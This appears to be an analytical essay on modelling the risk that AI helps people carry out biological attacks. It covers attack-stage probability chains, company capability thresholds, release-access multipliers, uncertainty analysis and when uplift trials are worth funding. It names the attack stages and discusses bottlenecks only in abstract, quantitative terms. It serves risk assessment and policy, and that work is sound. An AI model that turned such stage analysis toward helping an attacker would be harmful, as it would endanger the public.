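No published Bayesian network appears to cover a whole biological attack, with or without AI. The closest is a 2020 model of chemical terrorism in *Modeling and Risk Analysis of Chemical Terrorist Attacks*. Its nodes include the threat from different terrorist organisations, the attractiveness of targets, police defences and the city's emergency response. In the model, security checks reduce the chance of a successful attack more than any other measure, including patrols and surveillance. The type of organisation affects whether an attack succeeds, while the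 weapon has more effect on casualties. An analyst could use this structure for biological attacks but would need to add nodes for technical skill, AI and, if the disease spreads between people, contagion.

*Bayesian Biosurveillance of Disease Outbreaks* (2012) describes a much larger network, with about 20 million nodes, that represents every person in a city-wide area. It uses current data about these people to estimate the chance that an outbreak has begun after an outdoor release. The network starts from a release, so it can't estimate how likely an attack is. A similar network could still help estimate deaths per attack, because faster detection gives doctors more time to treat people.

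A European project may eventually produce a Bayesian network for biology. In February 2026, the non-profit FAR.AI announced that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to lead three years of work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*). The consortium includes SaferAI and SecureBio, which tests AI systems for biological risks. Its subcontractors include GovAI, where Righetti works, and Nemesys Insights, which helped develop the threshold-exceedance framework.

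The consortium plans to hold workshops with the AI Office to produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds, and to test AI systems against them. SecureBio (2026) says it will contribute existing biological tests, write new ones where there are gaps, and measure how human experts perform on them. Those measurements could help link benchmark scores to attack success, but the consortium would still need to estimate how a test score changes an attacker's chances. The two announcements contain plans but no risk model or estimates. SaferAI has separately said it is applying its six steps to the same group of risks.

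## A 2026 attempt to derive a biological risk threshold

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues applied SaferAI's six steps to biological attacks. They wanted to define a level of risk at which an AI system needs stronger safeguards, as a minimum threshold that all the leading AI companies could share. They built a chain of stages and worked out how to combine them, but concluded that the evidence was too limited to support a number. They did propose thresholds for cyberattacks and for AI that speeds up AI research.

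### Company thresholds read as expected harm

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each have a threshold for AI that would help people without specialist training carry out a biological attack. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes AI that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes "meaningful" help that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. Google DeepMind's 2025 wording, as Anterola and colleagues quote it, is closest to a risk formula. It describes uplift that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

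None of these wordings includes a number. Anterola and colleagues want to translate them into expected harm so outsiders can compare them. They follow Koessler and colleagues, who consider limits on risk more principled than limits on capability.

The translation shows how ambiguous the wordings are. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that it isn't clear whether OpenAI means enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. In Righetti's model, adding 0.01 percentage points to science graduates' laboratory success leaves the annual chance of an epidemic at 0.16 percent. Raising their success to 100 percent, with everything else at the baseline, gives about 3.3 percent, 20 times as high.

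The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI compares its AI with the tools of 2021, while a footnote to Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons suggests comparing with the best AI models of 2023. Both comparisons are getting harder to make. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) warns that attacks without AI will become difficult to observe as AI spreads. Trials with recruited participants may then be the only source of a baseline.

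*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that none of the 12 companies it graded had shown that their thresholds and safeguards keep the remaining risk below a stated tolerance. Google DeepMind scored highest on this criterion, at 50 percent, and half of the companies scored 10 percent or less.

### The chain of stages

Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages: planning, obtaining materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it for use, delivering it, and evading detection. Information is the main barrier to planning. Physical obstacles mostly limit obtaining materials and delivery, while hands-on skill mostly limits preparation. Enhancement also takes skill, but they treat it as partly an information problem because software can help with design. Language models therefore help most with planning, while specialised biological design tools could help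 more with enhancement.

The chain doesn't fit every attack it is meant to cover. The companies' lower thresholds concern known agents, which an attacker might use without enhancing them. SaferAI's method would leave out the enhancement stage for such an attack, since including an unnecessary stage makes the product too low. Evasion is also an awkward last stage, because the authorities could intervene at any point. Evasion plays almost no part in the rest of the argument.

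### Alternative routes within a stage

Multiplying stage probabilities treats each stage as a single gate. But an attacker may have several ways through a stage and need only one of them to work. The attacker then fails only if every route fails. If the routes are independent and the attacker can try them all, the chance of failing is the product of the routes' failure chances, so:

chance of passing the stage = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

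Each r is the chance that one route works. If three routes each have a 10 percent chance of working, the attacker fails with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent, and succeeds about 27 percent of the time. Anterola and colleagues apply this correction to obtaining materials and to delivery.

Suppose, with invented numbers and leaving evasion aside, that an attacker has an 80 percent chance of passing the planning stage, 50 percent for enhancement, and 10 percent for each of the other three stages. The chance of completing all five is 0.04 percent, or one in 2,500. If obtaining materials and delivery each have three routes, each with a 10 percent chance of success, the overall chance rises to 0.29 percent, or about one in 340. An analyst who counted only one route at those two stages would understate the risk by a factor of about seven.

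That result depends on the routes failing independently. If one attacker in ten can succeed by all three routes and the rest can't succeed by any, the chance of passing the stage stays at 10 percent. If each route works for a different tenth of attackers, the chance rises to 30 percent. Anterola and colleagues leave open how many usable routes there are, but suspect that the number depends on the attacker's skill. The correction is unnecessary if experts have already estimated the chance of passing the stage by any means.

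When a stage has several routes, changing one has a limited effect on the chance of passing the stage. If AI doubles the chance of success on one of the three routes from 10 to 20 percent, the chance of passing the stage rises from 27 to 35 percent. If a safeguard instead closes one route completely, the chance of passing falls from 27 to 19 percent.

### The bottleneck argument

The chance of completing a chain can't exceed the chance of passing its hardest stage. Anterola and colleagues therefore argue that even very large gains at the information stages may hardly raise an attacker's overall chance while the physical stages remain very hard to pass.

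As in the earlier example with a nearly closed stage, this point is about absolute risk. But an easy stage can't raise the ratio much either, because its probability of success is already high. Going from 80 to 100 percent raises the product by only a quarter, while improving a stage at 10 percent could raise it as much as tenfold. AI systems already score near the maximum on tests of planning knowledge, so better AI may add little more to planning.

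The table continues the invented example, with three routes for materials and for delivery.

| Effect of AI | Planning | Materials | Enhancement | Preparation | Delivery | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 27% | 50% | 10% | 27% | 0.29% |
| Planning and enhancement become certain | 100% | 27% | 100% | 10% | 27% | 0.73% |
| The other three stages become twice as likely | 80% | 54% | 50% | 20% | 54% | 2.4% |
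| Both | 100% | 54% | 100% | 20% | 54% | 5.9% |

Perfect help with planning and enhancement adds less than half a percentage point, but it adds about 3.5 points once the other stages have become easier.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which concerns an AI model for designing proteins, argues that a tool can matter even if it doesn't affect the chain on its own. It concludes that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps easier. If each of those four became 1.5 times as likely to succeed, the whole chain would become about five times as likely to succeed. This relative increase is compatible with the bottleneck argument, which concerns absolute risk. The paper does not estimate how much easier each step could become.

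Anterola and colleagues warn that automation is already eroding the physical barriers. They cite AI agents that designed 92 antibody fragments, which laboratory tests then validated, and a system that uses smart glasses and robots to assist with laboratory work in real time. None of the work they cite produced a weapon or measured a stage probability, so it is better evidence of the direction of change than of its speed. They call the bottleneck a "monitored, time-limited assumption", but they found no test that covers delivery, so nobody can yet monitor that stage directly.

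### Why they stopped short of a number

Anterola and colleagues assign no values to the number of attempts, the chance of success at each stage or the death toll. There have been almost no past attacks, so they couldn't calibrate these values or check experts' estimates of them.

The cyber part of the paper shows why such a check matters. For one type of attack, multiplying stage probabilities gave an 8.4 percent chance of success. In a test on a simulated company network, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 runs. The two figures differ sevenfold, though both are meant to estimate the same quantity. Anterola and colleagues note the discrepancy but do not resolve it. A biological model could contain an error of the same size without anyone noticing.

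They also looked for a test that could track the danger as AI improves. It had to be widely validated, relevant to the whole chain, and unsaturated, meaning that AI systems haven't reached the top of the scale. The best-established virology test is unsaturated, but it covers only one stage. Leading AI systems score about 52 percent on it, and human experts score about 22 percent. Long-form questions about planning are saturated.

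Anthropic's expert trials come closest to covering the whole chain, but other organisations can't replicate them. Participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and the ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.97. Anthropic then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. Anthropic published no uncertainty intervals for these results, so the apparent trend may be noise. Gupta and colleagues list a ratio of 2.53 for Opus 4, probably from a different task, which would put the model above a twofold limit instead of below it.

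Anterola and colleagues say that no published biological study combines estimates for each stage, coverage of the whole chain, an explicit baseline and acceptance across companies. The trial by Gupta and colleagues, published the same month, has the first three. For AI-assisted biological plans, the lower of its two expert panels' average estimates was 7 percent for delivering the weapon and 2.6 percent for causing mass casualties. But these estimates are opinions about written plans, and the trial covered only one company's AI system.

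Gupta and colleagues also count a gain as material only if it reaches a tenth of the scale, which is 10 percentage points for a probability. If the probability of passing each of three stages rose from 5 to 10 percent, none of the gains would qualify, even though an attacker would be eight times as likely to pass all three.

### The proposed trigger

Anterola and colleagues describe a trigger to apply once the missing estimates exist. Experts would estimate AI's effect on each stage, and a Monte Carlo simulation would combine their answers into a distribution for the ratio of success with AI to success without it. The trigger would fire if the 90th percentile of that ratio exceeded a limit set in advance, such as 2, and the gains were concentrated in obtaining materials, preparation and delivery. AI systems would first have to reach expert-level scores on tests of practical knowledge, as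 leading systems already do on the virology test.

A 90th percentile of 2 means that a tenth of the simulations show at least a doubling, so the central estimate could be well below 2. For example, if the ratio has a log-normal distribution with a median of 1.3 and a 90 percent interval that extends a factor of 2 either way, the 90th percentile is 2.2, above the trigger. If better evidence narrows the interval to a factor of 1.25 either way, the 90th percentile falls to 1.5, which gives companies a reason to collect that evidence. By the same method, the pooled result of Active Site's laboratory trial, a ratio of 1.32, has a 90th percentile just under 2, although that trial covered only part of the chain.

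The trigger isn't a limit on expected harm, however, because it doesn't account for the number of attempts or deaths. It also treats a rise in an attempt's chance of success from one in a million to two in a million the same as a rise from 5 to 10 percent, although the second adds 50,000 times as many successes per attempt.

The requirement that gains come from the bottleneck stages doesn't follow from the formula either. Anterola and colleagues include it so that gains in planning and enhancement can't set off the trigger if they leave the overall chance unchanged. But such gains couldn't double the overall chance anyway, and if planning help did double it, the risk would double too. The requirement makes more sense as a guard against experts reading too much into high scores on knowledge tests. Even then, excluding enhancement as saturated is odd, because the paper elsewhere describes tests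 of that stage as unsaturated.

The trigger is also aimed at attacks far larger than the minimum covered by SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. The law defines a catastrophic risk partly by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. Anterola and colleagues accept that their trigger could miss smaller attacks above that minimum, and present it as a complement to the law.

### Release conditions as a multiplier

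The same AI system adds less risk if fewer people can use it. Anterola and colleagues represent this with a multiplier:

harm added under a release condition = multiplier × harm added with public access

Public access through an online service open to anyone has a multiplier of 1. The multiplier depends on how many attackers get access, how much of the AI's capability they can use, how fast they can use it and how often they escape detection, plus an allowance for leaks. It must apply only to the harm that AI adds. If it applied to total harm, keeping an AI system inside the company would appear to prevent attacks that never needed AI.

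For cyberattacks, the paper uses a value of 2 for open weights, where anyone can download and modify the model, and 0.45 to 0.6 for public access with safety filters. It uses 0.001 to 0.09 for access limited to vetted users and almost zero for internal use. All of these values are the paper's own guesses, and it gives none for biology.

The range for vetted users reflects differences in attackers' skill, since skilled attackers are more likely to pass as legitimate customers. These differences could matter even more in biology. In Righetti's main scenario, AI adds 0.97 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic. If vetting reduced the added risk by half for biologists with doctorates and by 99 percent for everyone else, the increase would fall to 0.07 points, and those biologists would account for nearly nine-tenths of the remaining increase.

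An analyst can also work backwards from a tolerable level of harm:

highest acceptable multiplier = tolerable added harm / harm added with public access

In Righetti's main scenario, public access to the AI would add 12,000 expected deaths a year. If society would tolerate 120, the multiplier can't exceed 0.01, so the company would have to show that its safeguards remove at least 99 percent of the added risk. An auditor could test this requirement, unlike a vague promise of "trusted access," but only if someone can estimate how many deaths public access would add.

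### Two readings of the missing number

A sceptic could conclude that decomposition models aren't ready to be used for setting rules on biological risk. The method needed numbers that don't exist, and the proposed trigger would depend on expert guesses about the stages with the least evidence. A company could choose experts who gave it the answer it wanted. On this view, regulators should rely on direct tests of AI systems and safeguards instead of claiming to calculate expected harm. But the missing numbers are not evidence that the risk is low, because no measurements support the claim that the physical stages will hold attackers back.

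A supporter would say that the exercise identified the need to measure AI's effect on obtaining materials, preparation and delivery. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that building a model is useful even before anyone can fill in the numbers, because it clarifies assumptions and exposes gaps in the evidence. This case is strongest if someone then fills those gaps, and Anterola and colleagues look to the FAR.AI consortium to do so.

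Righetti had published numbers a year earlier for a different purpose, despite the same lack of past attacks. A rough estimate can help officials decide whether a risk deserves attention, even if its interval spans a factor of 70. But when a threshold binds companies, different auditors have to reach similar verdicts by applying it, and nobody has shown that they can do that with a biological model.

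In the meantime, companies have to decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, and Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Under that approach, missing evidence leads to stronger safeguards, whereas safeguards would stay unchanged if regulators required proof that AI had doubled the chance of a successful attack.

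## Which factors matter most and what is worth measuring

A factor matters more if its value is very uncertain or if AI could change it a lot. Funders can't choose which factor to measure from the formula alone, because every factor in a pure product has the same proportional effect. Doubling the attempt rate, the actor pool, or the chance of success at any stage doubles expected deaths.

A factor's importance also depends on how many attackers it applies to. Righetti's model adds up the risk from three groups of attackers. Doubling the average toll of an epidemic doubles the total, because all three groups share that factor. Science graduates account for 19 percent of the baseline risk, so doubling their laboratory success raises the total by only 19 percent. In his main AI scenario, both figures are 60 percent.

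### Changing one factor, then two

Righetti tested this by varying two of the graduates' factors and keeping everything else at the baseline. Raising their laboratory success from 1 to 10 percent left expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising their attempt rate from 0.03 to 1 per million left expected deaths below 33,000 a year. Making both changes raised expected deaths above 100,000 a year.

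Multiplying his single values shows why. The results differ somewhat from his, which come from simulations.

| Graduates' laboratory success | Graduates' attempts per million per year | Deaths per year from graduates' attacks | Total deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | 780 | 4,100 |
| 10% | 0.03 | 7,800 | 11,100 |
| 1% | 1 | 26,000 | 29,300 |
| 10% | 1 | 260,000 | 263,000 |

Made separately, the two changes add about 7,000 and 25,000 deaths, a total of 32,000. Made together, they add 259,000, eight times as many, because the extra attempts come from people who are also ten times as likely to succeed. Righetti warns that such interactions are hard to measure and that ignoring them could badly understate the risk. A trial of laboratory skill would not measure this interaction if easier attacks also attracted more attackers.

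The last row is an extreme case, though, because one attempt per million is 33 times Righetti's estimate for graduates and more than three times the top of his 90 percent interval. If the attempt rate were at the top of that interval, a 10 percent laboratory success rate would give about 81,000 deaths a year.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

For biologists with doctorates, the squared widths of the factors' intervals add up to the squared width of the result's interval, so each factor's share of the spread is easy to calculate. The top of the result's range is about 1,750 times the bottom. The last column shows how much that range would shrink if analysts learned one factor's exact value.

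| Factor | Share of the spread | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 9.5% | 1,200-fold |
| Laboratory success | 9.5% | 1,200-fold |
| Operational success | 1.5% | 1,700-fold |
| Attempt rate | 38% | 360-fold |
| Chance of an epidemic | 3.4% | 1,500-fold |
| Deaths per epidemic | 38% | 360-fold |

The attempt rate and deaths per epidemic account for about three-quarters of the spread in estimated total deaths. Righetti also attributes his wide intervals to these two factors. A perfect laboratory trial with biologists would hardly narrow the estimate.

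But these shares are a poor guide to how much research could reduce the uncertainty. Righetti considers the evidence on epidemic severity among the strongest in the model, yet the interval for severity is as wide as any other. Much of that width comes from real differences between epidemics, which research cannot remove.

The small share for the chance of an epidemic is also misleading, because it probably understates how much the viability of known pathogens matters. Righetti lists this viability among the factors with the weakest evidence, but his interval of 10 to 40 percent leaves out zero, which would be the value if no known virus design worked.

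Statisticians often measure a factor's contribution with a Sobol index. The basic version is the share of the result's variance that would disappear, on average, if analysts learned that factor's true value. For independent log-normal factors, the Sobol indices of the logarithm of deaths are the shares in the table. If analysts use deaths instead, the six indices add up to only 8 percent. The other 92 percent of the variance comes from interactions, since the largest death tolls occur when several factors are high at once. Readers therefore learn very little from an index unless they know whether it was calculated for deaths or their logarithm.

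### What AI changes most

An analyst can also ask which factor produces the increase in risk from AI. SaferAI used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, to do this for its cyberattack models. When the factors are multiplied together, each one's share is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio by which AI changes it.

In Righetti's main scenario, AI multiplies graduates' laboratory success by 11 and their attempt rate by 2, so the risk from graduates rises 22-fold. On a logarithmic scale, laboratory success accounts for 78 percent of that rise and the attempt rate for 22 percent. For biologists, laboratory success accounts for the whole rise. Laboratory success is therefore the factor that AI changes most in this scenario, though it contributes modestly to the spread. It is also the one that researchers can measure in a trial.

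For computer attacks, by contrast, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* found no factor that consistently drove the increase in risk across its nine scenarios. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. A separate test measured how much the distribution of total risk shifts when one factor becomes known, and it suggested that all the factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty. Research priorities based on one kind of attack may therefore be wrong for another.

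Which people to test depends on how AI helps them. The table shows how much the annual chance of an epidemic rises in Righetti's baseline if AI makes one group more likely to succeed in the laboratory.

| Group | Laboratory success doubles | Laboratory success rises by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with doctorates | 0.12 points | 0.006 points |
| Science graduates | 0.03 points | 0.03 points |
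| Other people | 0.01 points | 0.10 points |

Biologists matter most if AI multiplies the ability people already have, but people without science degrees matter most if it gives everyone the same additional chance of success, because there are 200 million of them. A trial would need roughly a thousand people in each arm to reliably detect a rise from 0.1 to 1.1 percent, compared with fewer than 80 in Active Site's trial. A trial with biologists looks more practical.

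### What a trial is worth

The value of information depends on the decision it informs. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it as how much a signal could reduce expected loss if the decision-maker used it optimally. The expected value of perfect information is the reduction in expected loss from learning the truth before choosing. The expected value of sample information is the reduction from a particular study, which may give the wrong answer. Perfect information is always worth at least as much as a study, so its value is an upper limit on the value of any study.

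Health economists use these calculations to decide what to study. The version for a single factor, the expected value of partial perfect information, is the most a decision-maker should pay to learn its exact value. *Report of the WHO technical consultation*, on preventing a common respiratory virus, recommends using it to guide research funding. *Cost-effectiveness of early intervention in psychosis in Latin America* uses it to find which inputs most affect a decision about Chilean health services.

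The same method works for an AI company deciding whether to add a safeguard to a system it is about to release. The numbers in this example are invented, and the costs include those to society. The system either greatly improves graduates' laboratory success, adding $10 billion a year in expected harm, or doesn't improve it at all. Experts put the chance of the large improvement at 20 percent. The safeguard would remove 90 percent of the added harm but cost $3 billion a year, mostly by blocking legitimate research.

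The company could first run a trial and add the safeguard only if the result is positive. If the gain is large, the trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If there is no gain, the trial has a 10 percent chance of giving a false positive.

| Choice | Cost if the gain is large | Cost if there is no gain | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without the safeguard | $10 billion | 0 | $2 billion |
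| Release with the safeguard | $4 billion | $3 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Run the trial, then choose | $5.2 billion | $0.3 billion | $1.28 billion |
| Learn the truth, then choose | $4 billion | 0 | $0.8 billion |

Without more evidence, the company should release the system without the safeguard. Perfect information would save $1.2 billion over a year, and the trial would save $720 million. A trial costing $20 million is worth running unless waiting for the result delays benefits worth more than $700 million.

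A trial that is less likely to detect a real effect is worth much less. Active Site's trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If the trial in the example had the same chance of detecting the large gain, its value would fall to $192 million.

### When the result couldn't change the choice

A positive result in the original trial raises the chance of a large gain from 20 to 67 percent, and a negative one lowers it to 5 percent. Whether either result changes the decision depends on the cost of the safeguard.

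| Annual cost of the safeguard | Chance of a large gain needed to justify it | After a positive trial | After a negative trial | Value of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | 3% | Use it | Use it | 0 |
| $3 billion | 33% | Use it | Don't | $720 million |
| $8 billion | 89% | Don't | Don't | 0 |

The trial can't change the company's decision if the safeguard is cheap enough to use whatever the trial finds, or so expensive that even a positive result wouldn't justify it. Perfect information would still be worth at least $200 million in both cases, so a high value of perfect information doesn't mean that a particular trial is worth running. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) applies a similar rule to business projects. It doesn't recommend a pilot that costs more than its information is worth, unless there is another stated reason to run it.

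Other factors can make the trial worthless. If officials knew that attempts were ten times rarer than the example assumes, the large gain would add only $1 billion in harm, and a $3 billion safeguard would not be justified whatever the trial found. If they knew that attempts were ten times more common, the safeguard would be worthwhile even after a negative trial.

The attempt rate still may not be the best factor to study. Suppose it has two equally likely values, under which the large gain would add either $1 billion or $19 billion in harm. The average is still $10 billion, so the trial is still worth $720 million. Learning the exact attempt rate would be worth only $210 million, despite its 19-fold range, because the company still wouldn't know whether AI helped graduates. Other numbers could reverse the order, but a factor's share of the spread is clearly not the same as the value of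 measuring it.

Righetti's estimates suggest that trials matter less for cheap safeguards than for expensive choices, such as withholding a system. He puts the added harm in his main scenario at about $100 billion a year. A safeguard that cost $1 billion a year and removed nine-tenths of that harm would be worthwhile if the scenario had more than about a 1 percent chance of being right. A single negative trial may not lower the chance below 1 percent. But if his attempt rates are 30 times too high, the harm is about $3 billion a year, the scenario would need about a 33 percent chance of being right to justify the safeguard, and a trial could easily determine whether it is worthwhile.

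A trial is also useless if nobody can act on its result. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a deployment in which evaluators reported findings every two weeks, but engineers updated the live system only three times in five months. The paper suggests that the team was shorter on capacity to make fixes than on information, though it notes that the same pattern would appear if engineers had bundled many fixes into each update.

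### What researchers want to measure first

The US government has used a model of biological attacks to set research priorities. GAO reported that a biodefence centre at the Department of Homeland Security set its threat research agenda mainly from the results of the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment and the gaps it revealed. The gaps that officials considered most critical included biological agent data that strongly affected the estimates of consequences. Laboratories can work on those data, but they can do little to improve how the model represents attackers' choices, which the National Research Council had considered its most serious weakness.

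Proposals for what to measure about AI focus on success rates. Anterola and colleagues still need estimates of AI's effect on the stages limited by physical work or hands-on skill. They want the expert panels that provide these estimates to include specialists in biological weapons and biodefence, who can judge barriers that AI evaluators know little about. They also want more tests of how AI helps experts, since many existing tests involve novices.

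*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* proposes separate measurements for finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure. Recovery deserves more attention than it gets, because an attacker can try again after a mistake. The review also recommends reporting results for each type of user. According to the review, states will probably gain proportionally less from AI than other actors do, but even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms when a state already has specialists and advanced laboratories.

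Measurements also need to be fast, because even a careful result about an obsolete model is less likely to change a decision about a current one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts and calls evidence the "binding constraint" on reducing risk. One participant said that research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and used AI models created in 2022. The first two of the federation's five policy options are a rapid way to measure uplift and a sustained research programme with benchmarks and real-world studies.

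These proposals would do little to reduce uncertainty about the attempt rate. Righetti noted that government agencies may hold private information about it. Some participants at the federation's meeting suggested publishing general findings while sharing sensitive details through protected channels. Agencies could use such a channel to give modellers a narrower range for the attempt rate without revealing individual cases.

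There is no agreed way to compare such different projects. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues that no single measure captures how informative an evaluation is, and calls for research on how to weigh that information against the burden on companies. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends a simpler step, which is for researchers to specify which decisions depend on an evaluation before they build it. If the company in the example had to write down what it would do after each possible result, it would find out before paying for the trial whether any result could change its decision.
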